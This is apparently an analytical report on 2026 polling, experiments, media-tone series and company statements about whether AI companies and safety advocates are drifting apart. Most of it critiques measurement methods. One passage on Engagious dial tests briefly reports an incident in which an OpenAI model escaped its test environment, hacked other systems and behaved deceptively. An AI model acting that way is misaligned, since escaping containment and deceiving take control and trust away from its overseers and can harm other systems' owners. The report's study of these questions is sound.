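The first three questions make voters choose between issues, so they leave out almost everyone who cares about AI but cares more about prices. The last question lets voters call any number of issues a major factor, and larger shares said this about corruption and the cost of living. It also covers data centres, which some voters oppose because of electricity bills rather than anything an AI system might do. The 56% is therefore poor evidence that AI decided many votes. The low figures don't show that AI is irrelevant either, because a small group that votes on one issue can matter in a close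 race.

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranks issues by importance to voters. In January 2026 it surveyed 8,559 people through online panels and placed AI 29th out of 39 issues, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). By mid-September AI was 22nd, roughly level with crime, according to figures from David Shor of Blue Rose reported by Hashim and colleagues, who don't give the September sample size or the number of issues ranked. The rise is probably due at least partly to the attention AI received that month, but AI could also have moved up because other issues became less important to voters.

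*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that Blue Rose's AI research was Democratic message testing presented as neutral polling. It cites the last slide, where Blue Rose identifies rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". This is a good reason to be wary of the firm's tests of slogans and policies, but a weaker reason to doubt its ranking, since a firm looking for messages that win votes has little to gain from placing AI 29th.

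### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

Ethics critics complain that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Polls can't test this, because someone who worries about one danger may be the sort of person who worries about other dangers too, so Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments.

The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read nothing, while each of the other participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about catastrophe, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject rather than tone.

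Participants rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely it was, and how large its impact would be. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a convenient question afterwards. With so many tests, some will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the p-values. The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines. A result with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 is usually considered unlikely to be due to luck.

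| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI could cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
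| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. It fell by 0.42 in Study 2, as the distraction argument predicts, but the drop narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Study 3's published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any distracting effect there was small.

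The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a message about one risk makes them worry less about others. The finding that immediate harms worry people more is less certain, because it dates from 2024 and the warnings of September 2026 may have changed people's views. The experiment also tested the effect of a few headlines read in one sitting, rather than months of coverage.

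Field tried a similar approach with experts, randomly assigning each one of four readings. These included a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Each group had only about 28 people, so a modest effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Someone can rate both extinction and bias 10 out of 10 as dangers, but a foundation that spends $6 million of its $10 million AI research budget on preventing extinction has $4 million left for studying bias, even if its staff are as worried about bias as before. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, accepting that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

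To show that extinction warnings took money or time from other problems, researchers would also need evidence that the warnings caused the loss. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why such warnings and investment in AI rose together: ChatGPT caused a surge of investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. A better test would compare grants and hearings on bias, surveillance and extinction before and after a surge of warnings. It should also check whether the totals grew, because extra attention to AI could bring more money for all three.

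### Testing messages on conservatives and liberals

Campaigners want to know which arguments persuade people who don't already agree with them. Engagious, a research firm, ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to record their reaction to each part of a script.

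In the first round of dial tests, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

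The groups supported six specific policies, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred concrete measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore limits that the United States had to follow, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

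Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules and found one. It doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, and focus groups are too small to represent conservatives or liberals nationally. The firm also changed several things between rounds. It added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. The Hugging Face story may explain the difference between rounds, but the tests can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. A larger experiment could isolate its effect by randomly giving people scripts that are identical except for that story.

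Participants also heard a "techno-optimistic" script and found many of its promises about health, food and the economy hard to believe. Engagious tested that script as the opposing case to its own, and an AI company would probably have written a stronger one.

### Distrust and dislike

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively (The Next Web, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party more than the other.

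In September, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, according to polling that Hashim and colleagues cite. A person can believe an executive who calls a technology dangerous and, partly for that reason, not trust the executive's company to build it.

People assert mutual dislike between the industry and safety advocates far more often than they measure it. None of these surveys measures affective polarisation between the camps, because they ask the general public about institutions rather than asking people who work for AI companies how they feel about safety advocates, or the reverse. The Reddit study of toxic posts comes closer, but it measured rudeness among users who had joined communities to argue about AI.

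The feeling thermometer is a standard tool in political science for measuring a divide like this one. Respondents rate each group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the researcher subtracts each side's average rating of the other from its average rating of itself. If company employees rated their own side 75 and safety advocates 55, their gap would be 20 points. If the advocates rated themselves 80 and companies 25, their gap would be 55 points, and the hostility would come mostly from the advocates. A survey would need a separate group for safety researchers employed by AI companies, because they might feel warmly towards both sides.

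## Repeated measurements and whether the divide is growing

A single survey or count can show how far apart two groups are, but not whether the gap is changing. To claim that the divide is growing, a researcher has to measure it at least twice and keep three things the same each time: the population (the people, companies or news outlets studied), the rules for coding what they say, and the denominator (the total used to calculate each percentage). If one of these changes, the result can change even if nobody's opinion has.

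When comparing survey results, the easiest difference to overlook is the denominator. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-monitoring firm Carma, describes a survey in 19 countries that asked people which emotion they felt most strongly about AI. On one page, the share who chose trust rises from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, and on another it rises from 28% to 33%. The higher figures probably leave out the 8% or so who answered "None of these", since 30 ÷ 0.92 is about 33. Either pair is fine, but a reader who combined the 26% with the 33% would report a rise of seven points instead of four or five.

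The trend also depends on the starting date. In Gallup's polling (2026), the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so opinion has worsened sharply since 2025 but hardly changed since 2023.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of distance between the camps is the difference between their average positions on a stated question:

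gap = advocates' average − companies' average

It should be reported with the spread inside each camp, usually the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical member is from the camp's average.

In an invented example, advocates and five companies rate their support for binding limits on AI from 0 to 10 on two dates. The advocates average 9 both times. The companies score 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 on the first date and 2, 2, 7, 7 and 7 on the second, because two of them changed position.

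| How the researcher groups the companies | First gap | Second gap | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together at both dates | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 5 = 4 | Narrower by 2 |
| Companies scoring 7 kept separate at both dates | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | None |
| Companies scoring 7 kept separate at the second date only | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 2 = 7 | Wider by 1 |

Two companies moved towards the advocates and none moved away, but the measured gap shrinks only if the researcher keeps the same five companies together. A group defined by its position on a question can't show a change on that question, so keeping the 7s separate guarantees a gap of 7, even when it is done at both dates. Any company that changes its mind leaves the group, and the remaining companies still average 2.

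Separating them only at the second date is worse, and an easy mistake to make. For example, someone who counted Anthropic as an ordinary AI company in 2023 and as part of the safety camp in 2026 could find a growing divide between "industry" and "safety" that came entirely from reclassifying that one company.

The industry has moved closer to the advocates on average, but the companies have become more divided among themselves. The standard deviation among the five companies rises from 2.0 to 2.4, and the number of company pairs that disagree rises from four out of ten to six. If the remaining two companies also moved to 7, the gap between the industry and the advocates would fall to 2 and the companies would no longer be divided.

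The advocates' average of 9 can also hide a split among them. Four advocates at 10 and one at 5 average 9, but the one at 5 is closer to the companies at 7 than to the other advocates.

No published series of measurements appears to track the divide between AI companies and safety advocates over time. Existing series track the language and tone of news coverage.

### Danger language before and after ChatGPT

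The oldest and best-documented shift is in news coverage of AI after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news from the six months before the launch with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. They then used a program to label the kinds of situation each sentence described, such as a statement, a warning or something being at risk.

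Labels related to danger rose from 1.76% of all labels to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter. The share of labels for warnings tripled. Two people coded 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled.

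The same program labelled articles from both periods using the same rules, but the mix of outlets changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the launch, and the five Indian sites also had very little early coverage. The searches may also have favoured recent articles. Weighting each outlet equally, or dropping those with almost no early coverage, would show how much the change in outlets matters.

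Ryazanov and colleagues also report that the proportion of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, which gave danger labels more chances to appear. If every mention were equally likely to come with a danger label, the extra mentions alone would raise the proportion from 37.7% to about 47%. Danger labels' share of all labels doesn't rise just because articles mention AI more often.

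News about AI became more anxious, but the study doesn't separate the industry's warnings from those of safety advocates. Its later period includes the pause letter of March 2023, so some of the new warnings probably came from people who ran AI companies.

### Carma's reports on 2025 and 2026

Carma's reports come closest to a running series. Carma's *Hype, hope or harm?* covers 2025, and Sanchis covers the first half of 2026. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), an article for a public relations trade site, summarises Carma's report on the third quarter.

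| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12,000 | 6,006 | 3,481 |
| Markets | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Positive coverage | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| AI as an opportunity | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| AI as a risk or harm | 28% | 33% | 41% |
| Excitement | – | 31% | 32% (September) |
| Fear and concern | – | 25% | 38% (September) |

The rows for positive coverage, opportunity, risk and fear all point towards more worried coverage, but the details are less dramatic than the headline that fear has overtaken excitement. The 38% and 32% are for September alone, the month of Coxon's resignation, and a single month's figures vary more than a six-month average. Excitement didn't fall, and fear's share grew as the combined share of the other emotions Carma counts (trust, anger and indifference) fell from 44% of emotional signals in the first half of the year to 30% in September,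 if the categories stayed the same.

Positive coverage fell, but negative coverage can have risen by at most eight points. It was 28% in the first half of the year and no more than 36% in the third quarter, when 32% of articles were positive and another 32% were balanced. Balanced coverage appears to have dropped from 26% in 2025 to 12% in early 2026, before rising 20 points to 32%. Journalists may really have changed how they covered the subject, but the same pattern would appear if coders drew the line between "balanced" and "factual" differently each time.

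Carma's samples are similar but not identical. Each report covers 500 "tier-one" outlets, but the number of markets rose from 37 to 45, so Carma probably replaced some of the outlets. The first two samples also average almost exactly 1,000 articles a month, which suggests that Carma used a quota rather than counting everything the outlets published.

Replacing outlets can change the results because tone varies by region. Sanchis found that Asian media were the most inclined to present AI as transformational and that European media described its risks as more severe. If 60% of Asian articles and 35% of European ones were positive, an evenly split sample would be 47.5% positive, and one with twice as many European articles as Asian ones would be 43.3% positive, even if no outlet had changed its coverage. Carma could largely rule out this effect by recalculating the figures for the markets that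 appear in all three reports. A modest change in the regional mix could not explain a drop from 57% to 32%, so coverage very probably did become less positive.

The figures on who speaks are harder to compare. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that chief executives made up 43% of the leading commentators in 2025, ahead of academics at 26% and regulators at 20%. In the first half of 2026 chief executives had 30%, but Sanchis also lists "other senior executives", who had 25%. If Carma counted such people as chief executives in 2025, the business share rose from 43% to 55%. If it left them out in 2025, a fair comparison also excludes them from the 2026 total, and the chief executives' share fell from 43% to 40% (30 of the remaining 75 points). Sanchis's written summary also gives chief executives "almost half" of all commentator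 voices, which conflicts with the 30% figure.

Nonprofits and think tanks of all kinds had a 3% share in 2026, and academics had 14%. The series includes safety advocates in these two groups but doesn't count them separately, so it can't show whether their share is growing.

The company figures are probably more reliable, because a coder is unlikely to mistake one company's name for another's. Carma found that Anthropic's share of company coverage rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 22% to 21%. Dario Amodei's share of coverage of AI leaders also rose from 4% to 17%, while Sam Altman's fell from 33% to 28%. Sanchis attributes Anthropic's rise to its public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls.

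That rise could make the industry seem closer to safety advocates even if no company changed its position. Suppose one company scores 7 on binding limits, all the others score 2, and advocates score 9. The industry's coverage-weighted average is 2.2 when that company has 4% of the coverage and 2.85 when it has 17%, so the gap to advocates falls from 6.8 to 6.15. Readers would hear from a different mix of companies, which may matter for public opinion.

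Carma, which sells media monitoring and advice, wrote these reports for communications departments, and Sanchis's report includes eight lessons for public relations staff. Carma's business benefits from big swings in AI's reputation, but it has no obvious reason to favour either camp. A more practical concern is that Sanchis gives the number of outlets, markets and articles but no coding rules or measure of agreement between coders, so outsiders can't tell whether the categories stayed the same.

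### Why tone is not distance

Tracking the tone of articles over time, however accurately, would not measure the divide. Articles about Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply were frightening, but they showed Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreeing with Coxon, a critic of the company, that AI could destroy humanity. A coder would record more fear, even though the two men differed little on that question.

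Companies and advocates can also become more worried together. If both moved two points up a scale of concern, coverage would probably become more pessimistic, but the gap between them would stay the same. Lemke and colleagues faced a similar limit in Germany, where newspaper and parliamentary agendas converged on the same topics, but this didn't show whether anyone agreed about them.

The public's mood also does not necessarily follow the news. According to Sanchis, signs of trust in media coverage fell from 35% to 26% between 2025 and 2026, while trust among the public rose.

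### What the companies now say about pacing

Statements about specific proposals are better evidence of how far apart the two sides are, and in 2026 several of them moved toward the advocates' position. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that society may need the option to buy time.

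The signatories included senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Press coverage made the letter sound stronger than it was. ABC7 headlined its report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the signatories asked for the means to carry out a slowdown if it becomes necessary. Someone who thinks development should continue at full speed today could sign the letter.

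The number of signatures on the open letter does not show whether the divide is growing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 on 28 July, the letter's website later listed 1,171, and the Internet Governance Project cited 1,324. More signatures may only mean that more people have heard of the letter. Surveying the same employees repeatedly would show whether their views were changing.

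The companies had already become more open to slowing down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. Amodei later argued for pacing in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk also expressed support for the idea.

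On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. The Next Web reported that they wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

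Kaplan and Altman were arguing about how to measure a limit, which is a much narrower dispute than whether to have one. The contrast with March 2023, when the heads of the biggest developers didn't sign the pause letter, doesn't necessarily show convergence, because that letter asked companies to stop at once, while the 2026 proposals would have them slow down together, later, under certain conditions.

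The Future of Life Institute points out that the pause the companies call for would take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The calls also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

### Whether conduct has followed

The companies became less willing to pause alone even as they grew more open to a collective pause. The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals don't apply similar ones. The index's reviewers judged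 that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

These changes are consistent with what the companies say about pacing. A company that expects its rivals to continue may sincerely think that stopping on its own would only lose its lead to a less careful one. But the same argument is convenient for a company that never wants to stop, because it can support a pause in principle and rely on the conditions never being met. The sincere explanation would be more believable if the company worked hard on verification and on persuading competitors.

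The institute that publishes the index is itself a safety advocate. It consulted Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, on its 2023 pause letter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the other reviewers also have serious concerns about advanced AI. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

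The grades partly measure agreement with the institute. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, the institute's own campaign, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute without becoming any less careful.

Of the eight companies that the reviewers also graded in winter 2025, Meta improved, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai got worse, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. Treating these changes as a trend requires some caution because the assessment changed too. The institute kept 35 indicators, added two on serious incidents and military use, and added a reviewer. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the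 survey, so part of its fall may reflect missing information.

Adding a company to the index can change the average score even if no company has changed its behaviour. The eight returning companies averaged 1.39 on the index's scale, on which an A is 4. Including Mistral, a new entrant that scored 0.33, lowers the average to 1.27.

The finding about pause commitments depends much less on who the reviewers are, because anyone can compare a company's old framework with its new one. It is the best evidence in the index that companies have moved away from the advocates on a specific issue.

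The reviewers also compared what leaders say with what their companies do in politics. They contrasted Hassabis's public messages about safety with Google's largely uncooperative approach to policy. Musk personally supported SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, while xAI was silent on most policy questions. OpenAI opposed SB 53, another California safety bill, and reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. A study based only on interviews with chief executives would place all three companies closer to the advocates than a study based on their lobbying.

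A company's conduct sometimes looks at least as good as its rhetoric. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An action that costs a company money is better evidence of its position than a speech, but this one concerned military use, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would slow its research.

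The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September, will be easier to check than most promises because it now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Many advocates want outside audits, so the accord narrows the divide on that question, but it falls well short of binding limits on what companies may build.

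### Positions, hostility and divisions within industry

The leading American labs have moved closer to safety advocates' position on whether the world needs a way to slow AI down, but further from it on whether a company should stop by itself. No one has measured support for binding limits in the same companies at two dates, so there is no good basis for saying that the overall gap has grown or shrunk. Public statements are some evidence of convergence, while changes to company frameworks are some evidence against it. Where the two conflict, the frameworks deserve more weight because statements are easier to make.

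Some politicians have also changed their positions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that after Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who wants the United States to stay ahead of China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and supported guardrails. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. The two senators now seem to agree that the danger is serious, but "guardrails" could mean almost anything short of a ban.

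Hostility has become more visible. In September Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, while political groups and accounts with industry ties attacked safety advocates online. Both sides also spent heavily against each other's candidates. In November nonprofits took a much more confrontational step than signing a letter. Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

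Even these examples are ambiguous. Trump signed the accord with AI companies in the same month as his attack on AI fears, so his posts are a poor guide to what his administration will do. The nonprofits cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, so they and the executives they are suing may hold fairly similar views of the danger.

Hostility between the two camps has probably grown, given how much money and political effort each side now puts into defeating the other. But nobody has asked people in the two camps the same question twice about how much they dislike each other, so the evidence is a collection of incidents without a baseline. Dramatic incidents are also easier to find in 2026 because far more people are paying attention to AI.

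The case for growing divisions within industry is stronger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same one-sentence statement about extinction. By 2026 AI executives and investors were funding opposing political networks. Anthropic was in open conflict with the government over military uses that xAI was willing to support "without ideological constraints", and Mistral's leaders were still playing down the risks that Amodei was warning about. Some of this disagreement is old and has only now become public, since Meta's leaders didn't sign the extinction statement and Marc Andreessen was already calling for faster development in 2023. But the disagreements now affect contracts, campaign spending and proposed rules, and a single average for "industry" conceals more than it did three years ago.
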